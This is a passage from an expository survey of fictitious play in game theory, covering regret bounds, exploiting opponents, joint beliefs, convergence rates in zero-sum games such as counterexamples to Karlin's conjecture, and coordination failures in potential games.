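- If the player repeats *x*ₜ in the next round, then *x*ₜ still has the largest total, and the increase is zero.
- If the player switches to another action *y*, then *y* now has the largest total. Before round *t*, its total was no larger than that of *x*ₜ. So *y* can be ahead by no more than the difference between what *y* would have earned in round *t* and what *x*ₜ did earn. That difference is at most *D*, the gap between the player's highest and lowest possible payoffs.

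Total regret after *T* rounds is therefore at most *D* times the number of switches, counting one that is due in round *T* + 1, and average regret is at most

*D* × (number of switches) / *T*.

If the player switches actions infrequently, this bound tends to zero, and since regret can't be negative, it vanishes too. Fudenberg and Levine (1995) found the same condition independently in *Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play*. They add that a fictitious player who meets it gets nearly the payoff that the most hostile opponents could hold the player down to.

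Computer scientists explain the bound by imagining a player who can see one round ahead and always takes the action that will have the largest total payoff once the round is over. The "be-the-leader" lemma shows that this player never has positive regret. A fictitious player takes the same actions one round late, so it can earn less than the first player only when the leading action changes. *Prediction by Random-Walk Perturbation* (2013) uses the lemma to bound the regret of a randomised rule through its number of switches. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) gives a closely related bound for fictitious play: if losses lie between 0 and 1, the total regret of follow the leader is at most the number of leader changes.

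Starting weights work like *W* imaginary rounds before play begins, where *W* is the sum of the weights. They can add at most *W* × *D* to total regret, which becomes negligible per round as play continues. Regret also stays non-negative, because the action that leads when the imaginary rounds are counted has gained at least as much since play began as the player has earned. For example, the matcher's total regret after six rounds of matching pennies is 2. Of this, 1 comes from the matcher's only switch, from tails to heads, which came when tails trailed by 1. The other 1 comes from the starting weights of 1.5 on heads and 2 on tails, which gave tails a lead of 1 before play began.

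If the same game lasts 5,050 rounds, the matcher switches 50 times, counting the switch due in the next round. The payoff range is 2, so the switches add at most 2 × 50/5,050, or about 0.02, to average regret.

Infrequent switching is sufficient but not necessary for vanishing regret. For example, a player whose two actions always have equal payoffs can alternate between them forever and have no regret. Regret depends on how far the abandoned action trails at each switch, and the bound assumes that this gap is always as large as possible.

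### When switching is infrequent

A fictitious player switches actions only when beliefs cross a line on which two actions are equally good. After *t* rounds, one more observation changes any frequency by at most about 1/*t*. If beliefs must move some fixed distance between switches, the runs of unchanged actions must lengthen in proportion to the number of rounds already played. For example, if each run is at least a tenth as long as all the play before it, the total number of rounds grows by at least 10% between switches, so there can be fewer than 100 switches in 10,000 rounds.

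So regret can persist only if beliefs stay extremely close to such a line and keep crossing it, with runs that don't lengthen. This sounds like a coincidence, and Monderer and colleagues suspected it was. They had no general description of when switching is infrequent, but wrote that it seemed to be infrequent "generically", and that this was easy to show for two players with two actions each.

Such coincidences do occur, even without a tie between actions. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) gives a two-player coordination game in which neither player is ever indifferent, yet both can keep a fixed positive regret forever.

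### Opponents who exploit the rule

Neither proof assumes anything about how the other players choose their actions, so the inequalities hold against fictitious players, random opponents and adversarial ones. An adversarial opponent can keep a fictitious player's regret high by forcing the player to switch actions.

Suppose the matcher in matching pennies now earns 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, and the opponent works out the matcher's next coin from the record and always shows the other side. The matcher then earns 0 in every round. Over *T* rounds, the opponent must have shown one of the two sides at least *T*/2 times, so always playing that side would have earned the matcher an average of at least 1/2 per round. The matcher's average regret is therefore at least 1/2, however long they play.

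Fudenberg and Levine (1995) point out in *Conditional Universal Consistency* that the same opponent defeats any rule that never randomises. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* states this as a theorem that every deterministic rule has worst-case average regret of at least 1/2. So no bound on the average regret of fictitious play can both hold against all opponents and tend to zero. This doesn't contradict the switching bound, because the number of switches may grow as fast as the number of rounds.

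The opponent does not even need to calculate anything. In *Consistency of vanishingly smooth fictitious play*, Faure and Benaïm (2011) start the matcher with weights of 1/3 on heads and 2/3 on tails, while the opponent plays heads in odd rounds and tails in even ones. The first rounds go as follows.

| Round | Matcher's weights (heads, tails) | Matcher shows | Opponent shows | Matcher's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
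| 1 | 1/3, 2/3 | tails | heads | 0 |
| 2 | 4/3, 2/3 | heads | tails | 0 |
| 3 | 4/3, 5/3 | tails | heads | 0 |
| 4 | 7/3, 5/3 | heads | tails | 0 |

The matcher switches after every round because the side it just played is behind. Tails trails heads by 2/3 after each odd round, and heads trails tails by 1/3 after each even round. Total regret therefore rises by 1 every two rounds, and average regret tends to 1/2.

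An opponent who tosses a fair coin also plays half heads and half tails in the long run, but the counts of heads and tails drift apart and take a long time to even out. If the matcher's starting weights differ by half a point, as in the earlier matching-pennies table, the expected number of switches in 10,000 rounds is only about 80, so the expected average regret from switching is at most 0.008. The opponent's long-run frequencies are the same in both cases, so they alone can't determine the player's regret.

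Follow the leader is optimal against an opponent like the coin-tosser, whose moves are independent draws from one fixed distribution, according to a 2020 result by Hartline and others cited in *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms*. It fails against the alternating opponent because it ignores the order of events. Vanishing regret is a modest standard here. Fudenberg and Levine note that it requires the matcher to win only half the rounds against strict alternation, while a player who kept separate records for odd and even rounds could soon win nearly all of them.

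None of this establishes what happens when everyone uses fictitious play, because the opponents then respond to their own records of past play rather than trying to exploit anyone. According to *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025), the total regret of follow the leader can grow in proportion to the number of rounds against a hostile sequence, but when both players of a zero-sum game use the rule, the sum of their regrets grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In a coordination game, however, two fictitious players can fail to coordinate in every round, even though neither is trying to exploit the other.

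### Why the beliefs must be joint

With three or more players, both proofs depend on how a player combines the records of the others. Step 1 above requires the player's action to have the largest total payoff against the others' past play. Joint beliefs ensure this, but independent beliefs don't, because they may give a high probability to combinations of actions that have never occurred.

Suppose a player faces two opponents who always take the same action as each other, A in half the rounds and B in the other half. The player chooses between M, which yields 3 if the opponents' actions differ and 0 if they match, and S, which always yields 0.5.

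A player with independent beliefs sees that each opponent takes A half the time and estimates the chance that they differ as 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2. M then appears to be worth 1.5, three times as much as S. The player chooses M and earns nothing, but finds no evidence against M in either opponent's separate record. If the opponents alternate between A and B and the player starts with a weight of 1 on each action of each opponent, the estimated chance that they differ never drops below 4/9. M therefore always appears to be worth at least 4/3, and the player chooses it forever.

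This player never switches, so by the switching bound its average regret would be zero, apart from a vanishing contribution from the starting weights. But the player earns 0 per round and would have earned 0.5 by playing S, so its average regret stays at 0.5.

A player with joint beliefs soon stops choosing M. If this player starts with a weight of 1 on each of the four combinations of the opponents' actions, then after *t* rounds the estimated chance that those actions differ is 2/(4 + *t*), so M appears to be worth 6/(4 + *t*). This value reaches 0.5 after eight rounds and keeps falling. The player loses 0.5 a round for eight or nine rounds, then switches to S for good, so total regret is 4 or 4.5 however many rounds follow.

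The two opponents could themselves be fictitious players. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) describes a game in which two players each earn 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. If both use fictitious play from certain starting weights, they match in every round, alternating between A and B. If a third player, with actions M and S, watches them and also uses fictitious play, whether that player has regret depends on whether its beliefs about them are joint or independent. The original two have regret in either case.

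The same problem can occur in auctions. The bidder with value 7 and independent beliefs keeps bidding 2 and never wins when its rivals take turns bidding 5. A fixed bid of 6 would have earned 1 per round, so the bidder's average regret is 1.

Viossat and Zapechelnyuk also arrived at joint beliefs, but they started from a class of rules designed to make regret vanish. They showed that players who use these rules end up taking approximately best responses to the record of past play, which with more than two players is the record of opponents' joint actions.

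### Converging beliefs and vanishing regret

Monderer and colleagues show that belief convergence and vanishing regret are separate properties and that neither implies the other.

If the frequencies of play in a two-player game converge to an equilibrium, the payoff each player expects in the next round approaches that player's equilibrium payoff. But if two fictitious players keep failing to match in a coordination game that pays 1 for a match, their beliefs converge to the mixed equilibrium, and each expects about 1/2 but receives 0. Both actions are equally good at that equilibrium, so the players can keep switching often.

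In Shapley's three-action game, by contrast, beliefs never converge, but the runs between switches grow exponentially. Switching is therefore infrequent, and regret vanishes.

A proof that beliefs cycle therefore doesn't rule out the welfare guarantee. To derive vanishing regret from convergence, one must also use some special feature of the payoffs or show that players switch actions infrequently. Monderer and colleagues prove that if the frequencies in a two-player game settle on one equilibrium and players switch infrequently, each player's average payoff tends to the payoff in that equilibrium. They left open what happens to average payoffs if the frequencies approach the set of equilibria without settling on any one.

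## Zero-sum games: regret vanishes, sometimes very slowly

Fictitious play has vanishing regret in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, from any starting weights and under any tie-breaking rule. The proof combines a 1951 theorem by Julia Robinson with a short calculation.

### Two regrets and one gap

Call the players Row and Column, and let Column pay Row in each round (if the payment is negative, Row pays Column). After some number of rounds, let

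- *P* be Row's average payoff,
- *H* be the average payoff that Row's best fixed action would have earned against Column's past actions, and
- *L* be the lowest average payoff to which Column could have held Row with one fixed action, given Row's past actions.

Row's average regret is *H* − *P*. Column received −*P* on average and could have received −*L*, so Column's average regret is *P* − *L*. The two regrets add up to

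(*H* − *P*) + (*P* − *L*) = *H* − *L*.

This difference is the duality gap, the sum of what the players could gain by best-responding to each other's average strategy. It is zero exactly when the average strategies form an equilibrium.

*P* cancels, and it is the only one of the three numbers that depends on which actions coincided in the same round. So in zero-sum games, the sum of the regrets depends only on how often each player chose each action. In the six rounds of matching pennies, for example, *H* is 2/3, *L* is 0 and *P* is 1/3, so each player has an average regret of 1/3. If the players instead drew their coins independently from their average strategies, the matcher could gain 2/3 by best-responding and the mismatcher could gain nothing, so the sum would still be 2/3.

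Robinson proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* that the gap tends to zero. Since a fictitious player's regret is never negative, neither player's regret can exceed the gap, so both regrets vanish. Monderer and colleagues explain this by fictitious players' optimism. In a zero-sum game, one player's optimism amounts to pessimism about the other's payoff, so in the long run both must be realistic.

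Every zero-sum game has a value *v*, the average payoff that Row can guarantee with a suitable mixed strategy and that Column can hold Row to. The value always lies between *L* and *H*, and so does Row's average payoff *P*, because neither regret is negative. As the gap between *L* and *H* closes, *P* must therefore tend to *v*. Monderer and colleagues noted in 1997 that nobody had known this, since Robinson's theorem covered only *H* and *L*, the payoffs that the players expect.

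### Why the gap closes

Robinson's proof uses induction on the number of actions to show that, for any ε > 0, the players' combined regret eventually stays below ε per round. Their total combined regret is the gap times the number of rounds, and *a* denotes the largest payment in the game, in absolute value.

1. Divide the play into blocks of *s* rounds.
2. Suppose that every action of both players is a best response at some point in a block. An action that had the best total at some point in the block can't be far behind at the end, because one round changes any total by at most *a*. At the end of the block, the totals of Row's actions therefore lie within 2*as* of one another, and so do those of Column's actions. The two ranges overlap, so combined regret is at most 4*as*, however long the game has already lasted.
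3. Suppose instead that some action is never a best response during a block. The players then behave as if that action did not exist, so they are playing a smaller game. By induction, if *s* is large enough, combined regret rises by less than ε*s*/2 over the block.
4. Now look back to the last block of the first kind. Combined regret was at most 4*as* when it ended and has since grown by less than ε/2 per round. Once the game has lasted 8*as*/ε rounds, combined regret is therefore below ε per round.

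The induction starts from a game in which each player has only one action and so can't have regret. Robinson's argument works for both simultaneous and alternating moves, though she remarks that alternating play seemed to converge faster in numerical examples.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, but the induction in its proof implies one. Reaching accuracy ε takes about 8*a*/ε times as many rounds as reaching accuracy ε/2 in the games with one action fewer. Reducing a game with *m* rows and *n* columns to a single row and column takes *m* + *n* − 2 deletions, so the number of rounds needed is at most of order (1/ε)^(*m*+*n*−2), and the gap after *t* rounds is at most of order *t*^(−1/(*m*+*n*−2)). For two players with ten actions each, the exponent is −1/18, and halving this bound takes 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, times as many rounds.

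### Karlin's conjecture and the role of ties

In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap always shrinks at least as fast as *t*^(−1/2). Total regret over *T* rounds would then grow no faster than √*T*, as standard no-regret algorithms guarantee against any opponent. Matching pennies fits the conjecture because each run is one round longer than the last, so the number of switches, and therefore total regret, grows like √*T*.

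*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) disproved the conjecture for players who may break ties differently each time. In its game, Row and Column each choose a number from 1 to *n*, and Column pays Row one unit if the numbers match. Row therefore chooses the number Column has chosen most often, while Column chooses the number Row has chosen least often. These counts are often tied.

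With two numbers, the gap shrinks at the rate Karlin predicted, even when ties are broken to make it as large as possible at each step. After 9,900 rounds, the gap is 0.01. With three numbers, the players can repeat the slow two-number sequence inside the larger game. Suppose Row has chosen all three numbers equally often and Column has chosen 3 most often. Row then repeats 3 while Column chooses 1 and 2, until Column's counts are level. Both players then follow the two-number sequence, using only 1 and 2, and their combined regret grows by exactly as much as in the two-number game. When Row's counts are level again, the cycle restarts. This gives a gap of order *t*^(−1/3), and with *n* numbers the same method gives *t*^(−1/*n*).

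The example works only if the players break each tie in a particular way. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved in 2021 that the gap in this game shrinks at Karlin's rate if each player always breaks ties by the same ranking of the numbers. In *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025), Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues proved the same rate, under any tie-breaking rule, for versions of rock-paper-scissors with any number of actions arranged in a ring, provided both players start alike and make the same choices. It therefore seemed possible that Karlin was right about every game without ties, and about games with ties if the players broke them consistently.

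### Slow convergence without ties

*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) disproves Karlin's conjecture that the gap shrinks at least as fast as *t*^(−1/2), even when ties are not the cause. In its example, each player has ten actions and no ties occur after the first round, but the gap shrinks only like *t*^(−1/3).

The game is symmetric, meaning that both players have the same actions and swapping their roles swaps their payoffs. If they start alike, they take the same action in every round, and each round is a draw worth zero. Call the total that a fixed action would have earned so far its score. A player's total regret is then the highest score. The action in use has that score, which doesn't change while both players use the action, because it earns zero against itself. So the highest score never falls, and it rises only when another action overtakes.

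In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1, the players' runs last 1, 3, 5, 7 rounds and so on. After 9*k*² rounds the top score is 2*k*, so after 900 rounds it is 20 and each player's average regret is about 0.022. Overtaking becomes rarer as the runs lengthen, so total regret grows only like √*T*.

Wang slows convergence by coupling three copies of rock-paper-scissors. While the players use one copy, they raise the scores of the next copy and lower those of the third. When the next copy overtakes the current one, the gaps between its three scores are the same as at a much earlier stage of ordinary rock-paper-scissors, when the runs were shorter. The top score therefore rises faster than it would if the players stayed with one copy. By the start of phase *k*, roughly 36*k*³ rounds have passed and the top score is roughly 2*k*², so regret grows like *T*^(2/3). The players use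 the tenth action only in the first round, to set the starting scores.

In Wang's simulation, the gap was about 0.36·*t*^(−1/3), or 0.0036 after a million rounds. In rock-paper-scissors it would be about 0.0013.

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) extended this idea in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* to construct games with ever slower convergence. For every whole number *k* ≥ 2, they construct a symmetric game with (*k* + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks like *t*^(−1/*k*). Both players must start with one particular action, but every best response after that is unique, so the result doesn't depend on how ties are broken. They also checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

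The construction starts from rock-paper-scissors with suitable starting scores. In phase *q*, the players cycle once through the three actions, playing them for 3*q* + 5, 3*q* + 6 and 3*q* + 7 rounds, and the top score rises by 1. The first enlarged game adds actions that keep sending the players back to earlier, shorter phases.

1. In stage *q*, the players go through phases *q* to 2*q* − 1 of rock-paper-scissors. This takes a number of rounds of order *q*² and adds *q* to the top score.
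2. An "endpoint" action then becomes the best response. Its payoffs copy those of the action that leads at the start of each phase, with an adjustment that tracks how many phases remain. Its score therefore stays below the top until the last phase ends.
3. After one round of the endpoint action, a series of "reset" actions take over. The first half of them lower the scores of all the older actions, and the second half raise them again. The older scores end up in the pattern that belongs to the start of phase *q* + 1, but all higher by the same amount, which doesn't affect the choice between them. The resets also take a number of rounds of order *q*² and leave the top score almost unchanged.
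4. The next stage starts from phase *q* + 1, whereas ordinary play would have gone on to phase 2*q*.

After *q* stages, the number of rounds is of order *q*³ and the top score is of order *q*², so regret grows like *T*^(2/3), as in Wang's game. Repeatedly adding new endpoint and reset actions to the enlarged game in the same way makes regret grow like *T*^(3/4), then *T*^(4/5), and so on.

The hard part is choosing one fixed set of payoffs that works at every stage. The payoffs that let the reset actions restore the older scores also determine how the older actions change the reset actions' scores. The reset actions' scores must stay below the highest score until those actions are needed. Abernethy and colleagues write the scores and run lengths as polynomials in *q*, which reduces infinitely many conditions to a finite set of equations for the coefficients. Going from order *k* to order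 *k* + 1 takes 2(*k* + 1) reset actions and one endpoint action.

| Result | Game | Ties | Gap after *t* rounds | Combined total regret after *T* rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson's bound | any, *m* by *n* | any rule | at most *t*^(−1/(*m*+*n*−2)) | at most *T*^(1−1/(*m*+*n*−2)) |
| Lazarsfeld and colleagues | rock-paper-scissors in a ring, players starting alike | any rule | at most *t*^(−1/2) | at most √*T* |
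| Daskalakis and Pan | matching one of *n* numbers | chosen to slow convergence | *t*^(−1/*n*) | *T*^(1−1/*n*) |
| Wang | 10 by 10 | none after round 1 | *t*^(−1/3) | *T*^(2/3) |
| Abernethy and colleagues | (*k* + 1)² − 5 actions each | none after round 1 | *t*^(−1/*k*) | *T*^(1−1/*k*) |

(The table leaves out constant factors, which depend on the game.)

With 20 actions per player, *k* is 4, so reducing average regret to a tenth eventually takes 10,000 times as many rounds. With 76 actions, *k* is 8 and it takes 100 million times as many. A learner whose total regret grows like √*T* needs only 100 times as many rounds for the same reduction. Regret vanishes in every zero-sum game by Robinson's theorem, but no single power of *t* bounds the gap in all of them, even without ties.

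These games are built to be slow, and the slow rate can take a very large number of rounds to appear. For *k* = 4, the first stage at the outermost level takes about 10⁶⁷ rounds. Daskalakis and Pan's simulations with random payoffs looked consistent with Karlin's rate, but nobody has a general description of the games in which that rate holds. It is also unknown how slow convergence without ties can be for a given number of actions. In the 20-action game the exponent is −1/4, while Robinson's bound would allow −1/38.

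Changing the rule can speed up convergence. *Optimism Without Regularization* shows that an "optimistic" variant can keep total regret below a constant. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) cites Harris's 1998 result that the gap shrinks like 1/*t* in continuous time.

### Frequencies that never settle

Some zero-sum games have many equilibria, and Robinson's theorem implies only that the frequencies of play approach the set of equilibria. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proves that in some of these games the frequencies never converge to any single equilibrium, whatever the tie-breaking rule.

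In Moon's simplest example, Row shows heads or tails. Column can either show a coin too, paying Row 1 if the coins match and nothing otherwise, or pay a flat fee of 1/4. If Row shows heads with frequency *p*, showing heads costs Column *p* on average and tails costs 1 − *p*. The fee is Column's cheapest choice whenever *p* is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every *p* in that range is an equilibrium strategy for Row.

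While Row's frequency is inside the range, Column pays the fee. Row receives it whichever side they show, so the fee doesn't change Row's comparison of heads and tails, and Row keeps showing the same side. If that side is heads, the frequency drifts up until it passes 3/4. Column then starts showing tails, which makes tails more attractive to Row, and Row soon switches. The frequency drifts down to 1/4, where the same thing happens in reverse. Each crossing takes about twice as many rounds as all the play before it. In a simulation of 10,000 rounds, Moon found that the frequency kept swinging between the two ends.

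Regret vanishes easily in this game because the players switch rarely. Row's average payoff tends to 1/4, the value of the game, even though Row's frequencies never converge. All equilibria of a zero-sum game give the same payoffs, so the question that Monderer and colleagues left open, about average payoffs when frequencies don't settle on one equilibrium, doesn't arise here.

Moon's theorem has four conditions:

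- Neither player has a strictly dominated action, that is, one that some other strategy beats whatever the opponent does. This is mostly a matter of tidying up, because fictitious players eventually stop using such actions.
- Row's equilibrium strategies fill a region of positive size within the set of all Row's mixed strategies. If Row has two actions, this means an interval, and if Row has three, it means an area and not just a line.
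- Every one of these equilibrium strategies uses all of Row's actions.
- Row's initial frequencies lie outside the equilibrium set. Starting without any weights satisfies this condition.

Under these conditions, Column has a single equilibrium action, which gives Row the same payoff whatever Row does, like the fee in the example. Row's frequencies can't settle inside the region, because Row keeps repeating one action until the frequencies leave it. To settle on the edge, Row would have to keep using every action. But each time Column departs from the equilibrium action, some of Row's actions gain payoff relative to others, and these differences accumulate. For the lagging actions to catch up often enough, Column's departures would have to grow faster than the number of rounds, which is impossible.

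If payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the equilibrium is almost always unique and the problem disappears, but the problem is a real possibility when payoffs are whole numbers or follow some other pattern. Moon points out that a player could wait forever if they declare the game solved only once their own frequencies stop moving.

### Why welfare is not at stake

In a zero-sum game, welfare is always zero. Adding a positive constant to the payoffs makes welfare positive, but still the same for every outcome. *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2025) therefore calls price-of-anarchy questions trivial in constant-sum games.

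Suppose the winner in matching pennies gets 1 and the loser gets 0. Welfare is then 1 in every round, which is the optimum, even if the opponent predicts every move the matcher makes and the matcher's regret never vanishes. Slow convergence therefore doesn't reduce welfare in this game.

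## Potential and two-strategy games: beliefs converge while payoffs can stay at zero

The payoffs that players receive cancel out of the sum of their regrets in a zero-sum game, but not in potential games and two-strategy games, the other two classes on the survey's list. Beliefs still converge in these games, but two players can fail to coordinate in every round.

### How a potential makes beliefs converge

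A potential game has a single function Φ of everyone's actions such that, whenever one player alone changes action, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ. In the drivers' game, Φ is 1 if the drivers keep to the same side and 0 otherwise, which is also each driver's payoff. In general, Φ need not equal welfare or any player's payoff. A combination of actions that maximises Φ is a pure equilibrium, so every potential game with finitely many actions has at least one.

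Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, gives a way to test whether a game has a potential without guessing Φ. One player changes action, then a second player does, then the first changes back, and then the second changes back. The game has a potential exactly when the moving players' gains sum to zero around every such loop.

Monderer and Shapley (1996), in *Fictitious play property for games with identical interests*, proved that beliefs converge in every game whose best responses to every belief match those of a game in which all players get the same payoff. Potential games qualify, because paying every player the potential Φ instead of their own payoff never changes which action is best. The theorem holds from any start and under any tie-breaking rule. With three or more players, it assumes that each player treats the opponents' actions as independent.

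For two players, the argument runs as follows.

1. After *t* rounds, let *x* and *y* be the frequencies of the two players' actions. Let Φ(*x*, *y*) be the average value of Φ if the players drew their actions independently from these frequencies.
2. In the next round, each player takes a best response, and *x* and *y* move a fraction 1/(*t* + 1) of the way towards it. This raises Φ(*x*, *y*) by (*g*₁ + *g*₂)/(*t* + 1), apart from an error of order 1/*t*². Here *g*ᵢ is what player *i* could gain by best-responding instead of drawing from their own frequencies.
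3. Φ can't rise without limit, and the errors add up to a finite amount. So the sum of (*g*₁ + *g*₂)/*t* over all rounds is finite.
4. Suppose *g*₁ + *g*₂ kept returning to some level ε above zero. Frequencies move slowly late in the game, so each time the gains would stay above ε/2 for a number of rounds proportional to *t*, and would add at least a fixed amount to the sum. The sum would then be infinite. The gains therefore tend to zero, and the frequencies approach the set of equilibria.

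The gains in this argument compare a best response with independent draws from the record, and the argument never uses the payoffs that the players received. If both players always get the same payoff, with average *P*, and their best fixed actions would have earned *H*₁ and *H*₂, then their regrets add up to *H*₁ + *H*₂ − 2*P*. The theorem describes the long-run behavior of *H*₁ and *H*₂ but doesn't constrain *P*.

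### How slowly beliefs can converge

The theorem gives no rate, and convergence can be extremely slow. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (Panageas, Patris and colleagues, 2023) constructs a two-player game with *n* actions each in which both players get the same payoff and the only equilibrium is pure. From one particular pair of starting actions, the players need at least on the order of 4ⁿ·((*n*/2 − 2)!)⁴ rounds to get close to that equilibrium, whatever the tie-breaking rule. If they choose their first actions at random, the lower bound on the expected number of rounds falls by a factor of only *n*².

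With six actions, both players get the following payoffs.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Row 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Row 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The players start in the bottom left corner, where each gets 1, and spiral inwards through payoffs of 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 11. During run *k*, when each player earns *k* a round, one of them would earn *k* + 1 by switching, so the better action catches up by only 1 a round. The action in use starts the run with a lead of *k* − 1 for every round in the previous two runs, so run *k* lasts at least *k* − 1 times as long as those two runs together. Even if the players break every tie in favour of moving on, the runs last 1, 1, 4,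 15, 76, 455, 3,186, 25,487, 229,384 and 2,293,839 rounds, so they first earn 11 after more than 2.5 million rounds.

Beliefs are still far from equilibrium at that point, but slow convergence needn't mean regret or low welfare. Each player has averaged about 9.9 a round, or 90% of the optimum, and has switched only five times, so average regret is below 0.0001 by the switching bound.

### Two strategies and the role of ties

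In a game with two actions per player, a player's choice depends on the advantage of the first action, which is its expected payoff minus that of the second. This advantage is linear in the frequency of the opponent's first action. If it rises with that frequency for both players, or falls for both, multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive constant turns the game into a potential game. If it rises for one player and falls for the other, the game has the same best responses as a zero-sum game. Monderer and Sela (1997) explain in *Fictitious Play and No-Cycling Conditions* that convergence in these games therefore follows from the theorems for potential games and zero-sum games.

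Regret also vanishes in games of the zero-sum type. Multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive constant multiplies that player's regret by the same constant, and adding an amount that depends only on the opponent's action doesn't change regret. These two operations can turn the game into its zero-sum counterpart, where regret vanishes. Regret also vanishes if one player has an action that is strictly better whatever the opponent does, because both players then normally stop switching. The remaining candidates for lasting regret are games with two strict pure equilibria, like the drivers' game.

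The remaining case is a player whose advantage is always zero. Miyasawa's 1961 convergence proof for games with two actions per player needed its tie-breaking rule for this case. Monderer and Sela's *A 2 × 2 Game without the Fictitious Play Property* (1996) gives an example in which beliefs fail to converge without such a rule.

Suppose Row always gets zero, while Column gets 1 for matching Row's coin. Every action is a best response for Row, so any pattern of play by Row is consistent with fictitious play. Suppose Row shows heads until the frequency of heads reaches 3/4, then tails until it falls to 1/4, and keeps alternating this way. Moon describes a tie-breaking rule of this kind, which needs only one bit of memory. Each swing triples the number of rounds played. Column shows heads whenever Row's frequency of heads is above 1/2. When that frequency reaches 3/4, equilibrium requires Column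 to show heads all the time, but Column's own frequency of heads at these moments approaches only 5/8. Beliefs therefore never approach equilibrium. Yet Row has no regret, and Column's regret vanishes because Column rarely switches.

Later theorems avoid the problem by excluding degenerate games, in which a player gets the same payoff from two actions against some action of the opponent. Monderer and Sela proved convergence in continuous time for nondegenerate games in which one player has two actions and the other has three. The belief of the player with three actions is a single number between 0 and 1, and each of the three actions is best on one interval. Late in the game, beliefs move too slowly to jump over an interval, so this player can switch only between neighbouring actions. In the hardest case, this leaves two possible endless cycles, one through all six combinations of actions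 and one through four of them. Monderer and Sela show that the six-combination cycle can't last and that the four-combination cycle behaves like matching pennies.

Berger (2005), in *Fictitious play in 2 X n games*, extended the result to games where the second player has any number of actions, and to play that proceeds in separate rounds.

These theorems assume that players maximise expected payoffs. Liang, Mohammadi and Zhang (2026), in *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers*, study players who judge actions by other criteria, such as the average of an action's worst outcomes. Beliefs still converge for a broad range of such criteria when each player has two actions. When one player has two actions and the other has three, beliefs can fail to converge in continuous time, even if only the player with two actions is cautious in this way.

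### Two drivers who never match

In the drivers' game, let *d*₁ be what driver 1 would have earned so far by always keeping left minus what they would have earned by always keeping right, with starting weights counted as imaginary rounds. Define *d*₂ the same way for driver 2. Each driver keeps left if their number is positive and right if it is negative. A driver's number rises by 1 when the other driver keeps left and falls by 1 when the other keeps right.

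Suppose *d*₁ = 0.5 and *d*₂ = −0.5.

- Driver 1 keeps left and driver 2 keeps right. Driver 1 has now seen another "right", so *d*₁ falls to −0.5. Driver 2 has seen another "left", so *d*₂ rises to 0.5.
- Driver 1 now keeps right and driver 2 keeps left. The numbers return to 0.5 and −0.5, and the cycle repeats.

The drivers never match. Their beliefs converge to the mixed equilibrium, but they always earn 0, and average regret tends to 1/2 for both.

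Monderer and colleagues describe a version without starting weights. The drivers mismatch in the first round, and after every two rounds they face a tie because each has seen left and right equally often. If they always break the tie by repeating their last action, they keep mismatching. If they toss coins, they match with probability one half at each tie and then stay matched. In the version with *d*₁ = 0.5 and *d*₂ = −0.5, ties never occur, so no tie-breaking rule can help them match.

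The potential doesn't prevent the failure, because it tracks changes by one player at a time. Φ would rise from 0 to 1 if either driver switched alone, but it stays at 0 when both switch in the same round. The convergence proof uses Φ(*x*, *y*), which tends to 1/2 because independent draws from the drivers' frequencies would match half the time.

The drivers' game is (1/2, 1/2)-smooth, as checked earlier, so vanishing regret would guarantee 1/3 of the optimum. A direct argument raises the guarantee to 1/2. Each driver could always have matched the other at least half the time by sticking to the side the other chose more often, so two drivers without regret must earn at least 1/2 each, which is half the optimum in total. This argument amounts to using a coin toss as the deviation in the smoothness inequality, which makes the game (1/2, 0)-smooth. Under fictitious play, however, the two drivers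 here get 0% of the optimum.

### The same failure without indifference

In the drivers' game, the payoffs are symmetric, so a player whose record is evenly split is indifferent. We can check whether this symmetry causes the zero payoffs by using a version from Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, in which no record of past actions can make either player indifferent. If both drivers keep left, driver 1 gets 1 and driver 2 gets √2. If both keep right, driver 1 gets √2 and driver 2 gets 1. If they mismatch, both still get 0.

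Driver 1's number *d*₁ now rises by 1 when driver 2 keeps left and falls by √2 when driver 2 keeps right. Driver 2's number *d*₂ rises by √2 when driver 1 keeps left and falls by 1 when driver 1 keeps right. Without starting weights, each number is always the difference between a whole number and a whole-number multiple of √2. Since √2 is irrational, neither number can be zero once play has begun.

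If driver 1 starts on the left and driver 2 on the right, play continues as follows.

| Round | *d*₁ before the round | *d*₂ before the round | Driver 1 keeps | Driver 2 keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | left | right |
| 2 | −1.41 | 1.41 | right | left |
| 3 | −0.41 | 0.41 | right | left |
| 4 | 0.59 | −0.59 | left | right |
| 5 | −0.83 | 0.83 | right | left |
| 6 | 0.17 | −0.17 | left | right |
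| 7 | −1.24 | 1.24 | right | left |

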